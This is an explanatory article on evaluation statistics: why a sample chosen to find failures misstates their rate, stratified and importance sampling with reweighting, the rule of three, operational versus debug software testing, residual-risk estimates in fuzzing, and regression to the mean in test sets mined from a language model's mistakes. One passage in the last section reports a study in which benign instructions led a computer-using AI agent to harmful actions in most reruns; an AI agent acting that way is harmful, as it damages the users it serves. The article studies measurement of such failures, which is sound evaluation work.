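# Using evaluation data to find failures and to estimate how often they occur

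## Why a sample that finds failures misstates their rate

Organizations evaluate the systems they build or oversee mainly to find failures so they can be fixed, and to learn how often failures occur in ordinary use. The failure rate helps them decide whether to release a system, restrict it or leave it alone. Software testers, tax authorities, social media companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all evaluate systems for both purposes, but the two call for different samples. Failures are easier to find in a sample of the cases most likely to contain them, while estimating their rate requires a sample with a known relation to everything the system does. When failures are rare, nearly all the cases in such a sample contain none.

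People misstate the overall failure rate when they take it from a sample chosen to find failures. Suppose a company pulls 2,000 suspicious-looking chatbot conversations and finds a serious mistake in 100 of them. The resulting 5% is the rate among suspicious-looking conversations, and it could easily be forty times the rate among all conversations.

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose for one drug has one failure mode, however many people ask about that drug. The target population is the set of uses that a claimed rate is meant to describe, with each use counted as often as it occurs. Prevalence is the share of the target population in which a given failure occurs. A conditional rate is how often the failure occurs within a chosen set of situations, regardless of how common those situations are in use. The 5% above is a conditional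 rate. An item's selection probability is its chance of entering the sample. In a representative sample, every use has the same known selection probability, while a targeted sample favors items that somebody thinks are likely to fail.

*RealCompanion* (2026), a dataset for testing how well AI systems understand people from long records of real conversations, began with 1,227 user messages drawn without regard to whether a good reply required memory of earlier conversations. Only 40 of these messages required it, too few to compare memory-dependent messages with the rest. A search of the 11,581 unused messages therefore added 364 more that required memory. *RealCompanion* uses only the original sample to compute rates that describe the traffic. Pooling the two sets would have made about a quarter of messages seem to need memory, when the true share is nearer 3%.

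When a target population is divided into groups, prevalence is the sum of each group's share of use multiplied by its conditional rate. For example, suppose a company's chatbot handles ten million conversations a month. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, flags 2% of the conversations as risky, and 5% of those contain a failure. Of the other 98%, only 0.02% contain one. Per 100,000 conversations, the flagged group contributes 100 failures and the unflagged group just under 20, so the prevalence is about 120 per 100,000. The company does not know any of these failure rates, and it has the budget for people to review 2,000 conversations.

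### How many trials a rare failure needs

A representative sample needs no correction, since the share of failures in it estimates prevalence directly. But 2,000 conversations chosen uniformly from the ten million would contain only 2.4 failures on average, and about one such sample in eleven would contain none. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value over repeated samples, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the prevalence and n is the number of reviews. Here it is about 77 per 100,000, while the true prevalence is 120 per 100,000, so the company would learn little more than that failures are uncommon.

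Greater precision quickly requires many more trials. *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018), a set of lectures on estimation by random sampling, shows that holding the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes about 100 divided by the rate in trials. That means about 84,000 reviews for the chatbot, and a hundred billion trials for an event with a probability of one in a billion. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to language models. A model that fails once in 100,000 attempts needs about ten million trials to reach that precision.

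Often the sample contains no failures, and the standard error formula then gives zero even though the failure rate is still uncertain. Surgeons face this problem when they report a series of operations without a death or complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) describe the rule of three, which they credit to Hanley. If the event does not occur in n cases, and n is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

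If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Any higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. A clean run of 1,000 conversations is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, and showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 requires 300,000 trials without a failure. These figures use a 95% confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

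The rule also gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, which is three divided by the failure rate, or about 2,500 conversations for the chatbot. For the same chance of finding a specific failure mode that causes one in a hundred failures, the sample would need about 250,000 conversations. This is why representative samples work so poorly for finding failures.

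### Oversampling the risky group and correcting for it

The company can use the flags to get more from its reviews through stratified sampling, which means splitting the population into groups, or strata, and sampling each at a chosen rate. If it gives 1,000 reviews to each group, it will find about 50 failures in the flagged group and, on average, 0.2 in the other. The people who can fix the failures will then see twenty times as many.

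The raw failure rate in this sample is 2.5%, about 21 times the true prevalence, because flagged conversations make up half of the sample but only 2% of the population. Reweighting removes this distortion. The general method, proposed by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952 and described in the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling*, is to divide each sampled item's value by its selection probability and add up the results to estimate the population total. The inverse of the selection probability is the item's design weight, the number of population items it represents.

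In the even split, the company reviews 1,000 of 200,000 flagged conversations, so each has a selection probability of 1 in 200 and a weight of 200. Each unflagged conversation has a selection probability of 1 in 9,800 and a weight of 9,800. The 50 failures in the flagged sample therefore represent 10,000 failures, and the average of 0.2 failures in the unflagged sample represents 1,960. The total is 11,960 failures in ten million conversations, or about 120 per 100,000, which is the true rate.

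The correction works because an item with a 1-in-200 chance of being sampled counts as 200 items when it is sampled, so it counts as one on average. The estimate would still be right on average if the classifier's flags were worthless, but it would be less precise. The method does require a known selection probability above zero for every item in the population. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, who use such estimators at Pinterest, set a minimum selection probability for this reason (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026).

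The even split also improves precision. The standard error of a stratified estimate is the square root of the sum, across groups, of p(1 − p)/n times the square of the group's share of the population. Here it is about 46 per 100,000, down from 77. Almost all of the gain comes from making flagged conversations a much larger share of the reviews than they are of traffic. If the company had used the same groups but kept their natural proportions, with 40 flagged reviews and 1,960 unflagged ones, the standard error would have been 76.

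### How far to tilt the sample

Neyman (1934) showed in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* how best to divide a sample between groups. The standard error of the estimated total is smallest when the number of items from each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by its standard deviation. Statisticians now call this Neyman allocation. Larger groups need more reviews because errors about them affect more of the population, and more varied groups need more because each review provides less information about the group as a whole.

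For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), which is 0.218 in the flagged group and 0.014 in the unflagged group. Multiplying these by the groups' shares of the population gives 0.0044 and 0.0139, so the optimal allocation gives about 24% of the reviews to flagged conversations. Most of the reviews go to the unflagged group because it is 49 times as large, while the flagged group's standard deviation is only about 15 times as large.

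| Division of 2,000 reviews | Flagged | Unflagged | Failures found, on average | Standard error per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | about 40 | about 1,960 | 2.4 | 77 |
| Neyman allocation | 479 | 1,521 | 24 | 41 |
| Even split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 46 |
| Heavy tilt | 1,900 | 100 | 95 | 139 |
| Flagged only | 2,000 | 0 | 100 | 10, around a value 16% too low |

Moving from the Neyman allocation to the even split doubles the number of failures the company finds and increases the standard error by only about an eighth. The tradeoff gets much worse as more of the reviews go to the flagged group. With 1,900 of the 2,000 reviews there, the corrected estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error is nearly twice that of a uniform sample.

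Reviewing only flagged conversations finds the most failures, 100 on average, but gives the most misleading estimate of their rate. Even if an evaluator multiplies the flagged group's 5% failure rate by its 2% share of conversations, the estimate is 100 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81 to 119, which narrowly excludes the true value. More reviews would tighten the interval around the wrong number, because the 16% of failures outside the flagged group have a selection probability of zero, which weighting cannot correct.

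In discussing a survey of Polish workers, Neyman advised against a general practice of leaving out districts where workers were a small share of the population. That share was 60% in some districts and only 5% in others, but the sparse districts together could hold as many workers as the dense ones, and their family conditions could be very different. The same caution applies to examples that a classifier has not flagged, because the failures among them may belong to modes that the classifier has never caught.

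The optimal allocation also depends on quantities that are unknown before sampling. For the Polish survey, statisticians first drew a preliminary sample of 235 small districts to estimate the variability within strata, then a main sample of 1,621. Bad estimates of these quantities can make the result less precise than proportional sampling would, and an allocation chosen for one characteristic may work badly for another. When researchers could not say in advance which characteristics they would study, Neyman recommended sampling each group in proportion to its size. An evaluator who wants to estimate the prevalence of many unrelated failure modes from one sample has much the same problem.

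Neyman objected more broadly to choosing a sample by judgment so that it resembles the whole. The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics matched the national census, but other averages often matched poorly. Neyman argued that the accuracy of such a sample depends on assumptions that only an extensive inquiry could test. He attributed the method's good results to "the uncontrollable intuition of the investigator and good luck". Random selection within groups lets the statistician calculate how often a confidence interval will miss the true value, without knowing anything about the population. A hand-picked test set may happen to give the right failure rate, but nobody can tell from the test set alone how far off its rate is.

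### Importance sampling

An evaluator can also give each item its own selection probability instead of working with groups. Where a program generates the test cases, the evaluator can change the distribution from which it draws them. Importance sampling draws cases from a distribution in which failures are common, called the proposal distribution, and then reweights the results to match real use. The evaluator scores each draw 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, multiplies the score by the case's probability in real use divided by its probability under the proposal, and averages the results. A case that is 25 times as common under the proposal as in real use gets a weight of 1/25.

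The even split fits this description. Flagged conversations are 25 times as common in the sample as in use, so each gets a weight of 0.04, while each unflagged conversation gets a weight of 1.96. The weighted failures average 120 per 100,000, as before.

According to Owen, the estimate is unbiased if the proposal gives some probability to every case that both occurs in use and counts toward the result. The ideal proposal would draw only failures, each in proportion to its frequency in use. Every weighted draw would then equal the true failure rate, so a single draw would be enough. Building this proposal requires already knowing that rate, so evaluators approximate it, with very uneven results.

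One of Owen's examples shows how uneven the weights can be. A software project consists of ten tasks of random length and takes 18 days on average, and the goal is to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70. Quadrupling the average length of every task makes long projects common, but in a run of 10,000 simulated projects, a single project had 43% of the total weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain in which any delay holds up the whole project, and raised the number of simulations to 200,000. The estimate was 3.2 per 100,000 with a standard error of about 0.04, and its variance was about 1,200 times lower than ordinary sampling would have given. This worked better because the choice of tasks was based on rough knowledge of how the failure happens.

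That knowledge can be incomplete in ways that the results do not reveal. Owen also describes the cross-entropy method, which moves the proposal step by step toward the failures found in earlier draws. He uses it to estimate the chance that the larger of two independent random numbers exceeds a high threshold. Either number can cross the threshold, so the event can happen in two equally likely ways. The method drifted toward one of them and returned about half of the true probability. A mixture of proposals, with one component for each failure mechanism, avoids this error, but only for the mechanisms "that we know of", as Owen puts it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) raises the same difficulty for language models: reweighting applies only to failures that the altered model produces, and any batch of practical size may lack some kinds that the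 real model produces.

A partial remedy is to take a fixed share of the draws, say a tenth or a half, from the real distribution. Owen calls the result a defensive mixture. If the share is a tenth, no draw can have a weight above 10, so no single unusual case can dominate the estimate. The estimate loses some precision if the proposal was already very good. Rare failures outside the proposal's main region now have a chance of selection, though it may still be small.

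### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a sample less informative than an equally weighted sample of the same size, because a few heavy items can dominate the average. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision. The standard formula is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which equals the actual number of items when all weights are equal. In Owen's first attempt at the project example, 10,000 simulations had an effective sample size of 4.9.

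The formula uses only the weights, which can make it badly wrong when failures are rare. For the even split of the company's 2,000 reviews, it gives about 1,040, but the split is as precise as a uniform sample of roughly 5,700. For the Neyman allocation, the formula gives about 1,580, while the equivalent uniform sample is about 7,200 reviews.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, attribute the problem to the approximations behind the formula. The formula ignores what the evaluator is measuring, and its result can never exceed the actual number of items, even though a well-chosen proposal routinely outperforms ordinary sampling. They also give a case where the formula overstates the effective size. When the proposal is identical to the real distribution, all the weights are equal and the formula returns the actual number of items, yet the relative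 error of the estimate grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. The company's uniform sample is an example, since its effective size is the full 2,000 but it contains only two or three failures.

Elvira and colleagues propose, among other remedies, multiplying each weight by the quantity of interest before applying the formula. For a failure rate, this means counting only the failures. Suppose the even split finds 50 failures among the flagged conversations and one among the unflagged. The unflagged failure weighs 49 times as much as each of the others and supplies about half of the estimate. Under the modified formula, the 51 failures count as about four. This is a much better guide to how uncertain the estimate is, but it depends on the sample including the unflagged failure. Without that failure, the same calculation would have returned 50, making the estimate look much more reliable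 than it was.

### The group that looks safe

If 0.02% of unflagged conversations contain a failure, a review of 1,000 of them will find none about 82% of the time. The company would then have found 50 failures among flagged conversations and none among the 1,000 unflagged ones, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the problem is confined to the flagged group.

The rule of three does not support that conclusion. It applies to subgroups as well as whole samples, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug side effects in patients grouped by age or sex. If 1,000 reviewed conversations contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. The unflagged group makes up 98% of traffic, so it alone could contribute about 290 failures per 100,000 conversations, more than twice the true total from both groups. The flagged group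 contains nearly all the observed failures but adds comparatively little uncertainty, since its 95% upper limit is around 125 per 100,000.

Adding the two limits gives about 420, which is somewhat too high because both groups are unlikely to be at their limits together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three in general on these grounds, since combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies. A joint calculation would give a lower figure, but no valid method can bring the total below the limit for the unflagged group alone.

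The ordinary standard error, calculated from the sample, does not reveal any of this. The sample usually contains no failures from the unflagged group, so the calculation includes no uncertainty from 98% of the traffic, and the estimate is 100 per 100,000 with a standard error of 14. When one unflagged failure does appear, the estimate rises to 198 and the standard error to 99. The standard error of 46 given earlier is correct as an average over repeated samples, but hardly any individual sample would produce it. The usual 95% intervals, computed as the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, would contain the true prevalence only about three times in four.

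Reviewing more unflagged conversations lowers the bound, but slowly. To bring that group's contribution down to 120 per 100,000, the company would have to review about 2,450 of them and find no failures, which is more than its entire budget allows. A better classifier might leave fewer failures in the unflagged group, or even none, but it would not lower the bound. After a sample with no failures, the bound depends only on the size of the group and how many of its conversations the company has reviewed.

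## Software testing: seeking bugs or simulating use

People who evaluate a system usually fix the failures they find, so they can judge a set of tests by how reliable the system is after the fixes, as well as by how many failures the tests found or how precisely they measured the failure rate. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) uses reliability after fixes to compare two ways of testing computer programs.

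Software engineers call the distribution of inputs a program receives in actual use its operational profile. In operational testing, testers draw a representative sample of inputs at random from that profile and fix the failures they find. In debug testing, they choose inputs deliberately, either because they think those inputs are likely to fail or to cover a checklist, such as every function in the specification or every statement in the code.

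At the time, most of the industry relied on debug testing, largely because of intuition. The testing author Boris Beizer attacked Cleanroom, a development method that generally did without debug testing, for leading to "false confidence". Case studies had done little to settle the dispute. Theoretical comparisons were mostly based on how likely each method was to produce at least one failure, a measure that counts a bug users meet every day the same as one they meet once a decade.

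### One failure region

Frankl and colleagues use the term "failure region" instead of "fault", because programmers can usually repair the same failure in many ways and may disagree about which line was wrong. A failure region is the set of failing inputs that a particular fix corrects, and is the software counterpart of a failure mode. Each region has a failure rate, q, which is the chance that an input from actual use falls inside it, and a detection rate, d, which is the chance that a single debug test does.

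Suppose a program has one failure region, which a debug test hits with probability d and an input from operational use hits with probability q. If any test hits the region, the testers fix it and the program's failure probability drops from q to zero. Otherwise it stays at q. T independent debug tests all miss the region with probability (1 − d)ᵀ, so the expected failure probability after debug testing is q(1 − d)ᵀ. Operational tests each hit the region with probability q, so the expected failure probability after T of them is q(1 − q)ᵀ. Debug testing therefore does better whenever d is greater than q.

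With q = 0.0001, d = 0.001 and 1,000 tests, debug testing leaves 37% of the original risk and operational testing leaves 90%. These are averages over many possible test runs, each of which either removes the region or leaves it untouched.

The two kinds of test may not cost the same. If a budget pays for either T_D debug tests or T_R operational tests, debug testing is better when (1 − d)^T_D < (1 − q)^T_R. For small q and d, taking logarithms reduces this to dT_D > qT_R, so the better method is the one expected to hit the region more often. In the example, debug testing is better if a debug test costs less than ten times as much as an operational test. If engineers write the debug tests by hand at twenty times the cost of automated operational tests, the same money buys 20,000 operational tests, which leave only 14% of the risk.

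### Why finding more bugs can leave a worse program

Most programs have many failure regions. If region i has failure rate qᵢ and detection rate dᵢ, the expected failure probability after T debug tests is the sum of qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ over all regions. After T operational tests, it is the sum of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵀ. Debug testing gives a lower expected failure probability if its detection rate exceeds the failure rate for every region, but testers rarely have grounds for assuming that.

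Suppose a program has two bugs. The first has a failure rate of 0.001, and debug tests never reach it, perhaps because it involves ordinary inputs that no tester finds suspicious. The second has a failure rate of one in a million, and each debug test has a 1% chance of hitting it. A thousand debug tests will almost certainly find the rare bug, and fixing it lowers the program's failure probability from 0.001001 to 0.001. A thousand operational tests will almost certainly miss the rare bug, but they have a 63% chance of finding the common one. Fixing what they find lowers the failure probability to 0.00037 on average.

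If the program had fifty of these one-in-a-million regions, the debug tests would look even more productive because they would find all fifty, but they would remove only about 5% of the failure probability. The operational tests would find fewer than one region on average and remove about 60%. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing bugs to almost no effect.

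They also asked how testers should spread a fixed total detection rate across regions. With a single test, all of it should go to the region with the highest failure rate. As the number of tests grows, more of it should go to regions with lower failure rates, because testers gain nothing from hitting a region they have already fixed. However, a region should never have a higher detection rate than one with a higher failure rate.

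The better method can change as testing goes on. In one of the paper's examples, one region has a failure rate of 0.001 and nineteen others have rates of 0.0001. Debug testers divide their tests equally among twenty groups of inputs, each containing one region. A test in the first group has a 5% chance of hitting the large region, while a test in any other group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting its region. After 400 tests, debug testing has the lower expected failure probability, 0.00226 against 0.00250. The methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, the probability is 0.0007 with operational testing and 0.0019 with debug testing, which has removed the large region and, on average, none of the small ones. The testers could not tell when to switch, because the crossover depends on which bugs remain.

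A testing method can also do well on average but have a poor chance of meeting a required standard. In another of their examples, a program has one large region with a failure rate of 0.01 and five small ones with rates of 0.001 each, for a total of 0.015. The target is 0.01, so the testers, who have six tests, must find either the large region or all five small ones. Debug testers run one test in each of six groups of inputs, again with one region per group, and the test in the large region's group has a 1% chance of hitting that region.

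| Six tests | Chance of finding any region | Average failure probability left | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 8.7% | 0.0144 | 5.8% |
| Debug, certain to find every small region | 100% | 0.0099 | 100% |
| Debug, 70% chance at each small region | 99.8% | 0.0114 | 17.6% |
| Debug, 50% chance at each small region | 96.9% | 0.0124 | 4.1% |
| Debug, certain to find four small regions, 1% chance at the fifth | 100% | 0.0109 | 2.0% |

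Frankl and colleagues report an average of 0.0010 for the debug testers who find every small region, but their assumptions give 0.0099. If a debug tester has a 50% chance of finding each small region, a test aimed at one is 500 times as likely to hit it as an input drawn at random from use. Such testers nearly always find something, but they meet the target less often than operational testers do, because only one of their six tests can reach the large region, while any operational test can.

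To simplify testing, the model assumes that failure regions do not overlap, that testers notice every failure, and that all testers respond to a given failure with the same complete fix, which breaks nothing else. The paper questions the last assumption, especially for very reliable programs. The way a tester found a failure suggests a cause, so a tester exploring one group of inputs may fix the program only for that group. The model also leaves out the cost of repairs and measures the importance of a bug only by how often it causes failures. A rare failure that kills someone would count for very little, though testers could apply the same analysis to each level of severity separately.

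### Software that almost never fails

Operational testing does little to improve a program that is already extremely reliable. If the failure probability is one in a billion, a million operational tests have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a failure, and without a failure the testers have nothing to fix. Debug testing is then the only method with a realistic chance of improving the program, because testers can aim at conditions that hardly ever arise in use. It may still find nothing, or find only failure regions that inputs reach too rarely to matter.

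Even if debug testing gets a program to its reliability goal, it cannot show that the program has met it, because the tests are not a representative sample of use. Operational tests could show this, but by the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure. Developers of safety-critical software may therefore have to rely on improvements whose effect on the failure rate they cannot measure.

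### Average programs and bad ones

The comparisons so far concern a single program with known failure regions. Real testers do not know which bugs their program has, so they choose a method based on what tends to go wrong in similar programs. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) models this uncertainty by giving each possible failure region its own probability of being present.

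In the first example, a program may have up to ten large regions, each with a failure rate of 0.002 and a 10% chance of being present, and up to twenty small regions, each with a failure rate of 0.00002 and a 90% chance of being present. Debug testing has the same detection rate, 0.000135, for every region. The first test is about equally likely to reveal a failure under either method, but the operational test removes about thirteen times as much risk on average because it tends to reveal the failures that are common in use.

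After 16,384 tests, both methods have reduced the average failure rate from 0.00236 to 0.00026. About 10% of the debug-tested programs still have at least one large region, compared with almost none of the operationally tested ones. Those debug-tested programs are nearly as unreliable as the average program was before testing. After 32,768 tests, debug testing has a much lower average failure rate than operational testing (0.00003 against 0.00019), but 1.2% of the debug-tested programs still have a large region.

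This difference remains even when debug testers have remarkable insight. In a second example, they know where all 52 possible regions lie, but not how large each one is or whether it is present. They check the regions in random order, so they would clear any program of bugs in 52 tests. After 40 tests, when the two methods have the same average, 21% of the debug-tested programs still have a large region, compared with 3.5% of the operationally tested programs. Pizza and Strigini offer their general conclusions as conjectures because they worked from a few constructed examples. They suggest that operational testing would lose its advantage in weeding out bad programs only if debug testing were better at finding every possible region.

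Testers can also use both methods. In *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013) proposed a combined strategy to overcome the limits of operational testing when the goal is high reliability. Their probabilistic analysis and simulations favored it. The first example from Pizza and Strigini shows where a gain could come from. If testers split the 16,384 tests evenly, the operational tests remove almost all the large regions, and the debug tests find small ones about seven times as fast as further operational tests would. The average failure rate falls to 0.00010, less than half the rate either method achieves alone, and almost no program keeps a large region. The order doesn't affect the final average, but the operational tests should come first if somebody might cut the budget halfway through testing.

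Real projects have no such list of failure regions to plan from. Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues (2019) reported in *Hybrid Is Better* that testers still lacked clear guidelines for combining methods. Their paper *Adaptive Coverage and Operational Profile-based Testing for Reliability Improvement* describes a method that chooses tests using both the operational profile and a record of which code the tests have exercised. Frankl and colleagues advised large development organizations to measure how their debug tests perform compared with operational tests, and not to trust testers' opinions of their own skill.

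### Estimating what remains unfound

Testers cannot calculate the remaining failure probability, because the formula contains the rates of failure regions they have not found. They can estimate it from the failures they have seen, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces the method through their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new failure mode is the number of modes seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests.

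Suppose testers run 10,000 operational tests without changing the program, and 50 of them fail. They sort the failures into nine modes, which occurred 20, 12, 7, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Three modes occurred once, so the next test has an estimated 3 in 10,000 chance of revealing a new mode. Similarly, an estimated 3 in 50 future failures, or 6%, will belong to modes that the testers have not yet seen. Neither estimate depends on the total number of known modes.

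This works because the next failure is about as likely to have a new mode as a randomly chosen one of the 50 failures is to have a mode that none of the other 49 share. Exactly three of the 50 have such a mode. This reasoning assumes that all the tests come independently from the same distribution.

The estimate is closely related to the formula for operational testing. A mode with failure rate q occurs exactly once in T tests with probability Tq(1 − q)ᵀ⁻¹. Adding this up over all modes and dividing by T gives the sum of q(1 − q)ᵀ⁻¹, the expected failure probability after T − 1 operational tests and the resulting fixes. If the testers in the example fix all nine modes, they can expect the program's failure probability to fall from about 0.005 to about 0.0003. The second figure is rough because it is based on only three modes seen exactly once, which statisticians call singletons.

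Security testers often have no failures to count, because a week of fuzzing may produce no crashes. A fuzzer is a program that runs the software on huge numbers of generated inputs, often made by randomly changing sample files, to see whether it crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this problem to the one ecologists face when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. Each path that an input can take through the program's code is a species, and a crash on a known path also counts as a new species. The chance that the next input reveals a new species is then an upper limit on the residual risk, which is what security testers call the chance that the next input reveals a new crash.

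Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had reached 447 paths exactly once, for an estimated residual risk of about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had reached only 95 paths exactly once, and the estimate was below one in a million. AFL also displays the time since it last found a new path, which was 18 minutes at 12 hours and 31 seconds at 24 hours. That would have wrongly suggested that new paths were becoming more common, when they had become much rarer.

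The number of undiscovered paths is harder to estimate than their combined probability, because many very rare paths can together add almost nothing to that probability. At 12 hours, Böhme's method estimated that 78% of paths had been found, which implies a total of about 6,370. After a week, the estimated total was 5,408.

These estimates apply to inputs that the fuzzer generates, which may look nothing like ordinary use, so a residual risk of one in a million does not mean that one user in a million will see a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets residual risk as the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability that the tester missed, provided the attacker has no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer. The estimate does not cover inputs that the fuzzer cannot generate, because their selection probability is zero.

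### When the search adapts

AFL violates the assumption that the distribution doesn't change. It keeps inputs that reach new code and generates variants of them, an approach called greybox fuzzing. This makes nearby code easier to reach, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the run.

Suppose a million inputs have produced ten singletons, so the estimated chance of a discovery on the next input is 1 in 100,000. One input then gets past a check at the start of a file, and the fuzzer starts concentrating on variants of it. If one variant in a hundred reaches new code, the true chance of a discovery is now a thousand times the estimate. The estimate takes a long time to catch up because the million earlier inputs are still in its denominator.

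The libjpeg-turbo experiment had such a jump. Between 10 and 15 minutes into the run, the share of program statements that AFL had executed rose from 70.5% to 83.3%, while extrapolation had predicted 71.7%. Böhme still judged that the estimators performed well overall. But in the later paper *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially understate the risk in adaptive runs. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable may have needed a run orders of magnitude longer.

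Even without adaptation, the estimate can be much too high if testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, because a single input may execute a thousand new pieces at once, and each becomes a singleton. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth input raises the estimate from 0.04 to above 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton, so a thousand new pieces reached together count only once. On eight programs under non-adaptive fuzzing, the median error of their estimate was a fifth of the usual estimate's. Testers who used the usual estimate to decide when to stop would have wasted about seven times as much time as those who used the new one.

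Estimates were much less accurate for adaptive runs on these programs. One existing estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and typically about 2,600. Another was typically about 70 times too high, and Lee and Böhme's adaptation of it was still about 33 times too high.

Some researchers have suggested waiting until adaptation no longer matters, which they expect to happen when the number of code elements seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. The libjpeg-turbo run had not reached that point after a day, with 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the idea by comparing adaptive and purely random fuzzing on real programs, and by checking the estimates on synthetic programs where the amount of reachable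 code is known.

Human testers also adapt, trying similar inputs after they find a bug. Debug testers do this, and so do red teams, which deliberately try to make a system fail. Counting the failure modes seen only once in their records therefore gives no reliable estimate of what they have missed. To get one, they can run a separate set of operational tests and count the failures that belong to none of the modes already on their list. The share of operational tests that fail in this way estimates how often the program would still fail if they fixed every mode on the list.

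## Test sets built from a model's own mistakes

An ordinary computer program usually fails on the same input every time, so testers can save that input and run it again to check a fix. In hard-case mining, developers of language models similarly collect inputs on which a model has failed, or seems likely to fail, and test later versions on them. This is an easy way to see whether known problems persist. But the failure rate on these inputs is conditional on how they were selected, and the selection can distort even a comparison between two models.

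One way to build a hard test set is to have people write inputs until a model fails. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a web platform of the same name where the model answers each attempt immediately, so the writer can keep trying. Other people then check that the successful examples are valid. In the platform's first four language tasks, between 33% and 44% of the examples were confirmed model errors. Like a red team's attack success rate, these rates depend on the writers' skill and persistence.

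Developers can also start with a pool of questions and remove those that models answer correctly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very difficult academic questions, accepted a question with an exact answer only if every model in a panel of four to six got it wrong. Companies with a product in use can also search its logs for conversations that went badly.

### Why an unchanged model appears to improve

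Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can fail on an input in one run and pass in the next. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 inputs that each fail in 10% of runs, runs each one once, and keeps the 100 or so that fail. The model's recorded score on this set is zero. If the evaluator runs the same model on the set again, only about 10 inputs fail, and the score rises to 90%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Items selected for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one the next time, because the first result was partly luck.

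Real inputs differ in how often they fail. An input with failure probability p also has probability p of entering the set, so the expected failure rate on a rerun is the average of p² divided by the average of p, both taken over all the original inputs. If 900 inputs fail 1% of the time and another 100 fail half the time, the first run produces about 59 failures, and about 43% of those inputs fail again. Keeping only inputs that fail twice in a row removes nearly all of those with the 1% failure rate, but the rest still fail only half the time. The evaluator can avoid the problem by discarding the runs used for selection and running the old model again alongside the new one.

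*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports such a rerun, using 152 instructions that had led an AI agent operating a computer to do something harmful. The same agent received each instruction five more times and caused harm in 57.6% of the new runs. At least one of the five runs was harmful for 87.5% of the instructions. If all the instructions had been equally risky, that figure would have been about 99%. So most of the failures were repeatable, but some instructions probably cause harm only rarely.

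The size of a hard set also depends on how many times the evaluator tries each input. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), one model gave unsafe replies 7.5% of the time whether researchers drew 5 or 150 replies per prompt. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 with 5 replies per prompt to 1,554 with 150.

Turning off the random choice of words does not fully solve the problem. *Phantom Gains* (2026) ran an untrained model twice on 200 math problems, always taking the most likely next word. Nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, partly because the computer was processing many requests at once. An evaluator who had kept only the problems the model got wrong the first time would have seen the six gains and none of the nine losses. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that luck also inflates the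 top score on a leaderboard, because the model in first place was probably lucky as well as good.

A fair test of a repair gives the unrepaired model the same retries as the repaired one. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) removed most of a large model's specialized components to save memory, after which it often got stuck repeating itself on programming problems. On 130 new problems, the unrepaired model solved 89 at the first attempt and 104 when it could retry replies that had looped or run out of space. A version with trained corrections solved 116 with the same retries. The training therefore added 12 solved problems, but it would have seemed to add 27 if the unrepaired model had not been allowed to retry.

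### Items chosen against one model

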